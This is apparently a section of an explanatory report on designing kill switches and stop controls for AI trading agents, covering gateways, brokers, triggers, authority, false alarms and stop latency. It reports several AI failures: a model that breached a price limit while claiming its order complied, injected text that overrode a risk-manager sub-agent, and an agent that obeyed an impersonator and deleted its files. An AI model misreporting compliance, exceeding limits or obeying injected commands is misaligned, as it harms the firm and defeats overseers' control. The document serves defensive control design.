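In one case from the earlier runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4 per cent, far beyond the 10 per cent limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with all the rules. The checker rejected the order because it looked at the price and the account, not at the explanation. A stop also needs to work without relying on the agent's explanation.

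The check also has to be separate from the software that runs the agent. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) tested three designs against 36 unauthorised actions, including exceeding a limit and reusing old approvals. An agent with direct access to execution carried out all 36. A design that made its checks in the same software layer as the agent let 20 through. An independent control system, which issued a signed, single-use permission for one exact action, blocked all 36 and allowed all eight legitimate actions. These were scripted cases without a live model, so they show how the mechanisms behave rather than how often real attacks would succeed.

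Many trading agents include a sub-agent that acts as risk manager, but giving it the kill switch would put the stop back inside a model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, in which attackers used crafted text to override the risk manager's restrictions. This reversed its decision on 95.5 to 98.9 per cent of the days when an attack was possible. The risk manager may also be missing. Wang and Saxena found that four of the seven code releases they checked lacked a component that the paper or documentation described, and in one of them the missing component was the risk agent.

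A second model outside the agent is not a reliable block either. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to audit orders that the rule checker had already judged, it accepted more of the rejected ones when it could read the trader's reasons. Explicitly telling it to check the order reduced the error. A second model can help spot trouble, but the block should be ordinary code that does not use the agent's reasons as input.

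### Cutting off the model

Blocking access to the model works regardless of how the model would have answered. On 3 November 2026, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released such a switch for businesses that run AI agents. It works through an AI gateway, which carries an agent's requests to its models and is separate from the order gateway (EconoTimes, *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development*, 2026).

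In a press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), CrowdStrike also promises that an administrator can end an agent where it runs, prevent it from starting again and cut off its network access. But EconoTimes reports that CrowdStrike has given no date for ending agents on the computers where they run, and is still developing controls over cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers. On its site, CrowdStrike (2026) describes the product release as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

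Suppose someone had used this switch in the carmaker example, after the agent had bought 600 shares and sold 200 units of the fund. The agent would have made no new decisions, because it would have received no more answers from its model. The order for 400 more shares would have stayed at the venue, because the switch cuts only the connection between the agent and its model. If the agent also needed the model to decide on cancellations, someone would have had to cancel that order through the order gateway or the broker.

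The agent's program would also have kept running, and any fixed routine in it, such as one that renews expired orders each morning, could have gone on trading without the model. Slashdot also quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" and said it might not reverse transactions already under way.

The cut covers only models that the agent reaches through the connected gateway. To keep an agent running during outages, its builder may give it a second provider or a small model on its own computer. The agent may switch to one of these unless the cut covers them too. Many banks may not have even this much control. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting their failures.

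### Ending the process and revoking its access

Ending the agent's process leaves its working orders in place, and sub-agents on other computers, jobs the agent scheduled and programs it wrote can also keep running. Many companies run software that automatically restarts crashed programs. It may also restart an agent that was stopped deliberately, so operators have to disable it first.

Credentials are the passwords and keys with which the agent's tools log in to a broker or another service. Revoking them works even if nobody knows where the agent is running, but no issuer can revoke the key to a blockchain wallet. The key that sends orders may also be the only one that can cancel them, so the firm needs another key that can cancel orders and that the agent cannot reach. Changing a password may not end a browser session that is already open, and removing one trading tool does not stop the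 agent from trading through a browser or with a second key.

Firms can make this job smaller by giving agents less access. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to place an order from permission to use a particular account or instrument. Under its rules, a system must refuse a futures order from an agent that may trade only three named shares, even if the broker could execute it. The agent in the carmaker example needs access to one share and one fund.

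### Blocking orders at the gateway, the broker or the venue

If a firm has an order gateway, the gateway is usually the best place for the main block. The firm controls it, and a block there covers every broker and venue behind it without relying on the model to stop. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) proposes a similar control for crypto trading. It treats the model's output as an untrusted request and adds a check that the agent cannot bypass at the last step before an order goes out.

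In that design, the agent labels each request as opening, closing, modifying or cancelling, and the check allows, limits or blocks it. With these labels, a stop could block new positions but still allow cancellations. But the gateway should determine the label from the firm's records, because a faulty agent may label a new purchase as a closing trade.

A stop also has to apply to the whole agent, not to one order at a time. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) gives the example of a check that rejects an order for 60 lots (standard trading units) but accepts six orders for 10 lots at the same price. Once someone triggers a stop, the gateway should refuse every new order from that agent, whatever its size.

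A gateway block fails if orders can go around it, for instance through a broker's website. The firm can close most such routes by asking its brokers to accept orders only from the gateway. The block also fails if the fault lies between the gateway and the market. At Knight Capital, the router generated the unwanted orders, so blocking the parent orders that fed it would not have stopped the child orders it was already sending.

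This is why there should be a second block at the broker. It covers every order on the account, including those from a website or an app, and most retail customers cannot block orders any closer to the market. But it also stops anyone else trading on the account, and a crude version rejects the orders that the firm needs to close its positions. A venue's block is useful when the firm's and the broker's systems have both failed. It covers only that venue, though, and if the agent trades under a broker's membership, suspending the member would cut off the broker's other customers too.

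### Choosing how much to stop

A firm can stop one strategy, one agent, one account or all of its trading. CQG, a trading software company, built its *Emergency Controls* page in response to the EU's kill function requirement. An operator can use it to cancel working orders by broker, customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can cancel only buy or only sell orders. The operator must confirm the cancellation because it is irreversible. The system then shows the number of orders cancelled and any errors. CQG describes the page as a way to cancel orders, so an operator would also need to block new ones.

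A narrow stop leaves healthy strategies and their hedges in place, but it works only if the operator has identified the fault correctly. A sensible rule is to stop the smallest group of activities that is certain to contain the fault, then restart the healthy activities later. If one strategy is faulty and the agent's other strategies share its memory or data, that group is the whole agent. At Knight, where staff did not know which system was responsible, the group may have been the whole firm.

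The narrower stops are possible only if every order carries an identifier for the agent and the strategy. The gateway should attach the agent's identifier, based on the login that sent the order, so that a faulty agent cannot mislabel its own orders. Strategies are harder to label because an agent can invent a new one at any time. One solution is to make the agent register each strategy with the gateway, which issues an identifier, before sending any orders for that strategy. A hedge should carry the same identifier as the trade it protects. Otherwise, someone who stops the carmaker trade may leave the fund order that hedges it running.

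Academic systems offer few designs to copy. Ren and colleagues found that only a handful of the studies they reviewed link an order to the intent or authorisation behind it, and that only one, by Gong and colleagues, also records the human approval that released it.

Blocking one sub-agent is not enough if another can take over its work or the parent agent can start a replacement. Gong and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent a separate identity, which helps investigators establish which one acted. Each identity also has to include a record of the parent agent, so that a block on the parent covers every sub-agent, including any created later.

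When systems share credentials, revoking a key can stop healthy strategies or fail to stop a faulty agent. If three sub-agents log in to a broker with the same key, the broker cannot tell them apart, and revoking the key stops all three, along with any healthy strategy that uses it. If an agent is using another system's key, revoking the agent's own key does not stop it. Each agent should have its own key, and no other system should use it.

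### When the control service fails

In a typical design, a separate control service records whether someone has ordered a stop, and the gateway checks with it before passing an order. If the service crashes or the connection breaks, a gateway that "fails open" passes orders anyway, while one that "fails closed" refuses new orders until it can reach the service again.

Failing closed is the better default. The fault that makes a stop necessary may also break the control service, and if the gateway failed open, an attacker could disable the kill switch by taking down that service. The design by Gong and colleagues fails closed automatically because each action needs a fresh permission, which the control system cannot issue when it is down.

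This can lose the firm money when a hedge is due. In the carmaker example, if the control service fails just before the agent sells the next $10,000 of the fund, the gateway blocks the sale. The working order may still fill, which would raise the unhedged amount from $10,000 to $30,000. If car shares then fell by 5 per cent, the firm would lose $1,500 on the unhedged part, compared with $500 if the order had not filled and nothing if the hedge had been complete.

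The firm can limit this cost by having the gateway cancel working orders if the outage lasts longer than a set time. It can also let the gateway accept reduce-only orders, which can shrink a position but never enlarge or reverse it. The firm could then sell 200 of the carmaker's shares to bring the two sides back into balance at $20,000 each. The gateway would still block the missing hedge, because selling more of the fund would enlarge the short position.

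A person will still need to send some hedges by another route. Gong and colleagues argue that a firm should document this manual route before an outage, including who authorises its use, what evidence they must keep and how they reconcile the trades afterwards. Without such a route, staff under pressure may switch the check off.

### An agent with two brokers and three sub-agents

Suppose the carmaker trade belongs to an agent with three sub-agents:

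- **The stock trader** buys the carmaker's shares at Broker A, through the order gateway.
- **The hedger** sells the fund at Broker B, also through the gateway.
- **The researcher** reads news and runs programs that it writes. It also has a browser with a saved login to Broker B, which someone set up so that it could download account statements.

The gateway adds the agent's identifier to every order it passes on. Orders placed through the browser bypass the gateway, so they carry no identifier. The agent shares the account at Broker A with a healthy, unrelated strategy, but only the agent uses the account at Broker B.

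If the agent starts to misbehave and nobody knows which sub-agent is responsible, the minimum set of cuts is:

1. At the order gateway, refuse all new orders from the agent and its sub-agents to either broker, but let cancellations through.
2. At Broker B, block new orders on the account, which closes the browser route.
3. At Broker A, cancel the working orders that carry the agent's identifier and leave the healthy strategy's orders alone.
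4. At Broker B, cancel every working order on the account, including any that the researcher placed through the browser.

A single decision should set off all four. The blocks come before the cancellations because the agent could otherwise replace an order as soon as it was cancelled. The model and all three sub-agents can keep running for now because they can no longer trade. That gives the operators time to save the agent's record of its plans before they end its processes.

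The list is this short only because the gateway is the agent's sole route to Broker A. If the stock trader had its own copy of the key to that account, someone would also have to revoke the key, which would stop the healthy strategy too if it used the same key. If the gateway failed and let orders through, the firm would have to ask both brokers to block the accounts entirely. The firm could shorten the list in advance by giving the researcher a login that can read statements but not trade, which would make the separate block at Broker B unnecessary.

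## Who can trigger the switch, and on what signal

One decision should set off all the cuts in that example, so the firm has to settle beforehand who may make it and on what evidence. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) separates four questions that the phrase "kill switch" combines: what can be interrupted (technical affordances), who has the authority to interrupt it (interruption authority), what evidence is enough (epistemic triggers) and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). A working block at the gateway addresses only the first. The stop can still come too late if the only people who have noticed the fault lack the authority to act.

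### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it sees | What it can stop | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in charge of the agent | The agent's plans, orders and positions | One strategy or the whole agent | Its own mistakes |
| Independent risk officer | Positions and alerts across the firm | Any agent or desk | What the agent was trying to do |
| Account owner | Orders, trades and balance on the account | Whatever the broker's app allows | Anything that happens overnight |
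| Broker | Every order on its accounts | The account or the agent's login | Trades through other brokers |
| Clearing firm, which guarantees the trades to the clearing house | Completed trades and the money owed on them | Access to a venue, by asking the venue | Working orders |
| Venue | Every order on its own market | Orders and access on that market | Trades elsewhere |
| Regulator | Reports from firms and venues | A member or an instrument, by instructing the venue | Most of the first few minutes |

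For someone who runs an agent on a personal account, the operator and the account owner are the same person.

More than one party needs to be able to trigger the switch. The people closest to the agent know most about what it is doing, but they have the most reason to let it run because they profit if the trade works out. The broker and the venue have less at stake in the strategy but cannot tell one leg of a hedge from any other order.

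*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade body, the FIA, covers AI as well as older technology. It encourages trading firms to build a switch that can stop a single trading system and that both the trader and the person responsible for risk can operate. Exchanges that offer a switch should register which staff at each firm may use it, and the system should explicitly warn them of the consequences before they activate it. Brokers and exchanges should tell the firms they deal with when they might use a switch against them.

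The FIA also advises that a trader should not be able to override a stop imposed by the broker. This matters even more with an AI agent, which may use the trader's own login. In that case, the agent could lift any block the trader could lift.

### Asking a venue to cancel

A firm whose own kill switch has failed has to ask someone else, such as the trading venue, to cancel its orders. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019) describes how this worked at BrokerTec, CME's European market for government bonds and repos (short-term loans secured on bonds). BrokerTec could cancel a single order, all of one customer's orders, or every customer's orders in one instrument. It required customers who traded by algorithm to have their own kill function, so BrokerTec's was a backup.

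When a customer asks for the stop, the procedure has five steps:

1. An authorised person telephones customer support and asks it to cancel one or more orders.
2. The customer also sends an email that gives the trader, the order number, whether it is to buy or sell, the amount, the price and the firm's identification code.
3. Support staff check that the request is authorised and that the order is still unexecuted.
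4. A supervisor checks the cancellation too.
5. Support staff cancel the order, record what they did and email a confirmation.

If BrokerTec itself finds what looks like a duplicate or mistaken order, support staff ask the customer to confirm the mistake and then make the same checks. A clearing house can ask for a cancellation when a member has defaulted. The head of compliance passes that request to the head of customer support, whose staff cancel the orders and then tell the member. A regulator's instruction also goes through compliance, and the regulator may limit what BrokerTec tells the customer, to avoid tipping off someone under investigation. An agent's orders may therefore disappear without explanation, and the agent should not treat this as a technical fault and resend them.

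The policy sets no time limit for any step. A telephone call, an email and a supervisor's check suit a few mistaken orders better than a runaway agent, which may have thousands of orders that change while someone types the list. A firm that might need this route should register its callers in advance and get its list of orders from a source other than the agent, such as a drop copy (a separate feed in which a venue or broker reports the firm's orders and trades). The FIA recommends that exchanges provide a faster route by giving firms a channel for viewing and cancelling their own orders that does not depend on their trading connection.

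BrokerTec may later ask the customer why its own switch did not work, and it records each use by an algorithmic customer in that customer's annual risk assessment. This gives firms a reason to maintain their own switches, but it may also make them slower to call BrokerTec.

### Why one person should be enough

A second check makes sense when a venue cancels a firm's orders, but within the firm itself it mostly adds delay. At Knight Capital's average pace, every minute spent finding a second person would have added almost $150 million of unwanted trades.

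If a rule requires two people to stop an agent, one of them may be unavailable when needed. Suppose each is reachable 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other. The firm will then be unable to stop the agent about one time in ten. If either person can stop it alone, that falls to about one time in 400. Holidays and night shifts make absences coincide, so the real failure rate when either can act is higher, but still far lower than when both are required.

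Stopping too late also tends to cost more than stopping needlessly. A needless block loses some trades and may delay a hedge, but the firm can lift it, whereas a late stop leaves positions that the firm has to pay to close. It is therefore better to require a second signature for restarting than for stopping, because delaying a restart usually costs less.

Not everyone at a trading firm needs access to the kill switch. Perez describes a California rule for oil refineries, adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, that lets any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A trading firm can divide authority the same way. Anyone who sees something odd, including an engineer or a customer service clerk, should know whom to call, and the person on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone else.

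### Mistaken and hostile stops

A switch that one person can trigger can also be misused. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, according to Perez. Misusing a trading agent's switch may be profitable, since an attacker could, for instance, trigger a forced sale and buy at the low price.

An agent is a poor judge of who may stop it. Perez cites a case where an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. He argues that the check on a stop command should run independently of the agent, and that the agent should not decide whether to obey a valid command.

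Several safeguards reduce these risks without slowing a genuine stop:

- **Check identity in advance.** The people on duty can log in to the stop control at the start of a shift, so that they do not have to find a password in an emergency.
- **Give the stop login no other power.** A thief who steals it can then stop the agent but cannot trade, restart it or move money.
- **Keep the warning short.** One screen can name the agent, count its working orders and list the positions that will stay open.
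- **Make the forced sale a separate decision.** The firm can lift a mistaken block and send cancelled orders again, though they lose their place in the queue. It cannot take back a sale.
- **Tell everyone at once.** If the operator and the risk officer both hear of every stop immediately, they can quickly correct a wrong one.

A firm can also punish misuse of the switch afterwards. London's railway byelaws make it an offence to use an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which deters pranks without requiring passengers to ask permission. A trading firm also needs a rule that nobody will be penalised for a stop made in good faith.

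### When nobody uses the stop

Hesitation may be a more common problem than misuse. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed one within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference, and training does not always solve the problem. Perez reports that pilots break off only about 3 per cent of the unstable landing approaches they are required to abandon.

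Perez also looked for stops in about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. He set aside the cases in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A technical cut-off stopped the system | 32 |
| A company, court or public authority stopped it | 209 |
| Nothing stopped it, although a stop was available | 340 |
| Nothing stopped it, because nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 |
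| Nothing stopped it, because the technology was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or about 80 per cent. Perez does not count withdrawing a product after the harm was complete as a stop. Missing authority was the most common gap overall, but not for agents, which Perez defines to include self-driving cars and robots. In 35 incidents with agents, a way to stop the system was possible but did not exist, and in 30 of those the technology was missing. That is a reason to build the cut-offs before writing procedures for them, though only six of the 30 incidents involved software agents.

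Perez had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classify every incident report without seeing the other's answers. In about 80 per cent of cases the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa can look low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the classification in five.

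The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. It has no agreement score, and Perez chose to count deepfakes and similar content as a gap in authority. The database also over-represents failures, because a stop that prevents harm is rarely reported, so the 80 per cent figure does not estimate how often a stop would fail at a trading firm. The 340 unused stops are more useful here because they show that a switch can be available and still not be used.

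### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. This created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks. The account below comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the regulators fined the firm £27.8 million and £33.9 million respectively.

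The trader checked the basket's value on the screen. But the price feed for it was down, so the system used a price of −1 instead. The screen showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected to see.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors such orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, of which 18 are visible without scrolling. The trader overrides all those that a trader can override |
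| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The covering desk's monitoring system shows 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million |
| 09:07 | The trader opens a risk screen, sees a fast-growing short position of $800 million and realises that something is wrong |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the basket |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk, gets no reply and follows up four hours later |

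The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time of the cancellation, and it lost $48 million on them. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

The firm took about ten minutes to recognise the error and another three and a half to cancel the orders. Neither monitoring team helped. The covering desk, which usually watched clients' orders, noticed the market falling and called other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause, while its own monitoring system showed 284 alerts linked to a single trader. The second team's system had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders.

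A single alert showing the total value would have been harder to overlook than 284 separate ones. According to the PRA, Citigroup had already recognised after an incident in 2018 that its monitoring system did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence.

The alerts also didn't stop the orders, which continued if nobody responded. For an AI agent, the gateway should block new orders by default if nobody answers a serious alert within a short time. At Citigroup, the person who had made the mistake happened to look at a risk screen, but there may be nobody to do that when an agent trades overnight.

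### Whether good limits make the switch redundant

The FIA regards a kill switch as a last resort, for when other actions have failed or may not be feasible. It adds that the switch "may ultimately be considered redundant" if the trader, the broker and the exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls.

Citigroup's case partly supports this. Automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion before anyone at the firm noticed the error. The FCA found that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Such a limit is better than a kill switch because it stops the orders before they reach the market.

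But the argument holds only if the controls are adequate, and firms often discover that a control is inadequate only after an accident. Citigroup had limited total basket value on its New York desk since 2013 but had not extended the limit to London. Pre-trade controls also cannot withdraw an order already at a venue, and the FIA itself calls a firm's own switch a final backstop.

Using a switch only as a "last resort" is sensible when it halts a whole firm but too cautious when it halts a single agent. Knight's staff tried a repair first and made matters worse. Stopping a single agent at the first sign of trouble usually does little harm and gives people time to look for the cause.

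### Signals that can stop an agent automatically

No person can react within a second, so some stops have to be automatic. The rules below are illustrations for the agent in the carmaker example, which is supposed to buy 1,000 shares and sell 500 units of the fund.

| Signal | Possible rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | More than $2,000 in a day | Bad trades, whatever the cause | Trouble that has not yet cost money |
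| Position | More than 1,000 shares, counting those on order | Repeated or runaway buying | Rapid buying and selling that cancels out |
| Message rate | More than 20 orders a minute | A program stuck in a loop | A few very large orders |
| Rejected orders | More than 10 of the last 30 | An agent that misunderstands its limits or tests them | Harmful orders that pass the checks |
| Stale data | No price update for 30 seconds | Trading on old prices | Prices that are current but wrong |
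| Departure from the mandate | Any order for another share or fund | An agent that someone has manipulated | Harmful trades in the permitted share and fund |

A loss limit is the most obvious trigger but can be slow. An agent that buys heavily pushes the price up, so its position may show a profit until the buying stops. A position limit reacts sooner, especially if it includes working orders, as the FIA recommends. For example, an agent with a 1,000-share limit that holds 600 shares and has an order out for 400 more is at its limit. If it sends the 400-share order again by mistake, the total becomes 1,400 and the trigger fires before either order fills.

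Rejections need a higher threshold, because models that are working normally also break rules. Luo and colleagues measured a rejection rate of 8.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a trigger that fired at the first rejection would have about an 85 per cent chance of stopping the agent within 20 orders, if rejections were independent.

Missing data should count as a breach. At Citigroup, one of the 711 warnings concerned the basket's total value, but the system could not calculate it without market data and warned only that the value could not be found. The trader could override this warning. A safer rule would have blocked the basket until the system could calculate its value.

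The mandate check works best as a fixed list of permitted instruments and accounts. An agent can also drift from its task in a series of small steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 per cent of such violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. The study did not test trading agents. A monitor like this is useful for alerting a person, while the fixed list blocks trades outside the mandate.

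All of these triggers depend on their settings. The FIA advises that staff independent of trading should manage position limits where possible. At Citigroup, one control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 5 per cent. The electronic execution desk raised this threshold to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident more than two years later. The PRA also found that traders at the firm had changed another size limit 985 times in about a year without the required approval. If someone has to loosen a limit for a volatile week, the change should expire automatically when the week ends. The agent should have no access to the settings.

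### The price of false alarms

A trigger that checks an agent once a minute makes 390 checks in a US trading day of six and a half hours. Suppose each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping the agent when nothing is wrong. If the checks are independent, the trigger would make 98,280 checks over about 252 trading days and cause roughly ten needless stops a year. Six such triggers would cause about 59, or more than one a week. One trigger that checked every second at the same error rate would cause nearly 600.

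In practice the checks are not independent. On a volatile day, the loss or the message rate may stay close to its limit for hours, so false alarms cluster. This would cause fewer separate stops than the calculation suggests, because an agent that has already stopped cannot stop again, but the stops would tend to come on the days when an unfinished hedge is most dangerous.

Requiring two breaches in a row would reduce needless stops, but it would also delay every genuine stop by a minute. If the checks were independent, needless stops would fall from ten a year to about one in a thousand years. The real improvement is much smaller, because whatever caused a false reading at 10:00 is probably still there at 10:01.

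The response should depend on the signal. An order outside the mandate or a position far above its limit leaves little doubt that something is wrong, and the agent should stop at once. After a burst of messages or a brief gap in the data, the gateway can first alert the operator and accept only orders that reduce positions, then move to a full stop if the problem continues or nobody answers.

Some false alarms are worth accepting. If each needless stop costs $500 in missed trades, ten a year cost $5,000, so the trigger breaks even if it prevents one $100,000 loss every 20 years. The larger danger is that after repeated false alarms, staff will ignore the next one or quietly raise the limit.

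### Faults that nobody foresaw

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that kill switches will always work on agents. They argue that a switch triggered by certain events requires someone to anticipate and specify those events, which will often be impossible when an agent acts on its own in new situations.

This is a good objection to a list of causes, because nobody at Knight would have written a rule for retired code running again on one server out of eight. But loss, position and message rate measure effects, which look much the same whatever the cause. Knight's $2 million position limit would have caught the fault within moments if it had been able to reject orders. A mandate check avoids the problem by listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else, including actions that nobody imagined. A person with a button needs no list, because they can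 recognize that something is wrong before knowing what it is, as the trader at Citigroup did.

The objection still holds for harm that leaves all the measurements normal. Suppose an agent places small orders and cancels them before they can trade, which misleads other traders about demand. This form of market manipulation is called spoofing. If the agent does it slowly, at a profit and in the stock it is supposed to trade, none of the six triggers will fire. The venue's staff are more likely to notice, because they can compare the agent's orders with everyone else's. The firm may first learn of it when the venue cancels those orders and is not allowed to explain why.

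## How fast a stop must take effect

No matter who notices a fault, the agent keeps trading until the stop reaches every market where it has orders. The stop time is this whole interval, which has four parts. The times below are illustrative and assume an agent with one broker and one venue.

| Part | What happens | Automatic stop | A person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor or a person notices the fault | 1 second | 1 second |
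| Decision | A rule or a person chooses to stop the agent | Almost none | 180 seconds |
| Transmission | The command reaches the gateway, the broker and the venue | 1 second | 1 second |
| Cancellation | The venue removes the working orders | 1 second | 1 second |
| Total | | 3 seconds | 183 seconds |

If the agent trades at several venues, the slowest one determines the total stopping time. Three minutes is a realistic or even optimistic estimate for a human decision. Citigroup took more than 13 minutes to recognise an error and cancel the orders.

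### The most an agent can trade before it stops

Three numbers give an upper bound on the unwanted trading:

orders per second × average order value × stop time

An agent that sends 5 orders a second of $20,000 each can trade $100,000 a second. If the automatic stop takes 3 seconds, the agent can trade $300,000 before it halts. If a person first takes three minutes to decide, the agent can trade $18.3 million over the full 183 seconds.

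A position limit that still works caps the position the agent can build before the stop takes effect. If the gateway rejects any order that would take the position above $2 million, counting working orders, the agent reaches that limit after 20 seconds and its position cannot grow during the remaining 163 seconds. But the limit has to be able to reject orders, which Knight Capital's could not, and it has to use current figures. If the gateway recalculates the position only once a minute, $6 million of orders can pass between two calculations. An agent that alternates between buying and selling can stay under a position limit indefinitely, so the gateway also needs a limit on the total value traded.

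A faulty agent may trade faster or in larger orders than usual, so for a safe estimate the firm should use the highest rate and the largest order that its gateway accepts. If the gateway accepts 50 orders a second of up to $100,000 each, the bound for a 3-second stop is $15 million instead of $300,000. The firm should also add the value of any orders already at the venue when the fault began, since those can fill too.

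### From a loss limit to a stop time

A firm usually knows how much it is willing to lose, and can turn the formula round to find how fast the stop must be:

longest acceptable stop time = loss limit ÷ (orders per second × average order value × loss per dollar traded)

Suppose the firm will accept a $10,000 loss from one fault and assumes it loses 2 cents on each dollar of unwanted trading. It can then tolerate $500,000 of unwanted trading, which the example agent reaches in 5 seconds.

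The acceptable stop time depends heavily on the assumed loss per dollar traded. Citigroup lost about 3.4 cents on each dollar of shares it sold by mistake, and at that rate the acceptable stop time would fall to 2.9 seconds. Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of its final positions, which would reduce it to 1.4 seconds. Both firms moved the market with very large trades, so their figures are probably too high for a small agent in a heavily traded share. The loss per dollar also tends to rise with the amount traded, because the agent's own trades move the price against it. If it rose in proportion, doubling the stop time would quadruple the total loss.

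When a stop must take effect faster than a person can act, the firm can either automate the decision or slow the agent down. If the stop takes 183 seconds, the agent could send at most one $20,000 order every seven and a half seconds to stay within the same $10,000 loss limit. That may be acceptable for an agent that makes a few trades a day. The firm could also set a position limit of $500,000. A slow stop could then leave the agent holding an unwanted position for longer, but the position could not grow beyond that limit.

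### Where the rules give a number

RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), contains one limit in seconds that is relevant to a stop. Article 16 requires a firm's monitoring systems to generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that causes them. The example agent can trade $500,000 in five seconds, so if an alert arrives at the legal limit, the whole stop time calculated above has passed before anyone has read it.

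The rules set no time limit for acting on an alert. Article 16 requires firms to have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible" after one, which a recital qualifies with a reference to a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. Article 12 uses the word "immediately" for cancelling orders, but RTS 6 doesn't define it. The FIA also describes a kill switch as a control that "immediately disables" trading, without giving a number. A firm could take ten seconds or two minutes and still argue that it had complied, so it has to set its own limit.

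Article 15 of RTS 6 also requires a stop that does not depend on speed. After an algorithm has automatically repeated a strategy a set number of times, chosen by the firm, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If each repetition places one $20,000 order, a limit of 25 would cap the example agent at $500,000 whether it took five seconds or an hour. The rule suits an algorithm that repeats one strategy better than an agent that varies its approach.

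### What delays a stop

The simplest delay comes from polling, or checking for a stop command at intervals. An agent that checks every 10 seconds may keep trading for up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button. The delays add up along a chain of sub-agents. If a manager, a trader and the trader's helper each check the level above every 10 seconds, the command may take up to 30 seconds to reach the helper.

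An agent's permissions can also outlast a stop command. Many services give an agent a token, a temporary digital pass, and accept it until it expires without checking whether it has been withdrawn. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares checking every token with a central service, which adds a network step to each transaction, with using short-lived tokens of perhaps five minutes, which stay valid until they expire. It describes the extra step as acceptable in most cases. If the example agent's five-minute token were withdrawn just after it was issued, the agent could still trade another $30 million.

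In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated four ways of revoking the credential of an agent that performs 100 operations per simulated time step.

| How the credential stops working | Operations after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| The control service notifies the agent, which takes 5 steps | 500 |
| The agent checks the credential every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| The credential expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
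| The credential runs out after 50 uses | 50 |

In the first three rows, a faster agent does more damage. The cap on uses applies at any speed, so it is useful when nobody can guarantee that a stop will arrive on time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends such caps for this reason, and calls withdrawing credentials along a chain of delegation a "largely unsolved" problem.

Notifying agents sometimes works better than capping uses. In another of Parakhin's simulations, where ten slower agents shared a chain of delegated permissions, notification allowed about 15 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 32 under a cap of 60 uses. Each credential also has its own cap, so three sub-agents can do three times the damage of one. A trading firm has to combine the cap with a maximum order size, because an agent could otherwise use its remaining operations to place very large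 orders.

When a stop is triggered, some orders may already have passed the firm's check for it. If the gateway checks orders only as they join a queue, the stop will not block those already waiting, and 50 of them at $20,000 each would add $1 million of trading. The gateway should therefore check each order again as it leaves the queue.

Tool calls cause a similar problem. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that in every one, an action could still take effect after someone had cancelled the run. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that withdrawing an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. If the agent gets no reply and tries again, it may buy twice, because the first order may have gone through. Giving both attempts the same order number lets a broker that checks for duplicates reject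 the second.

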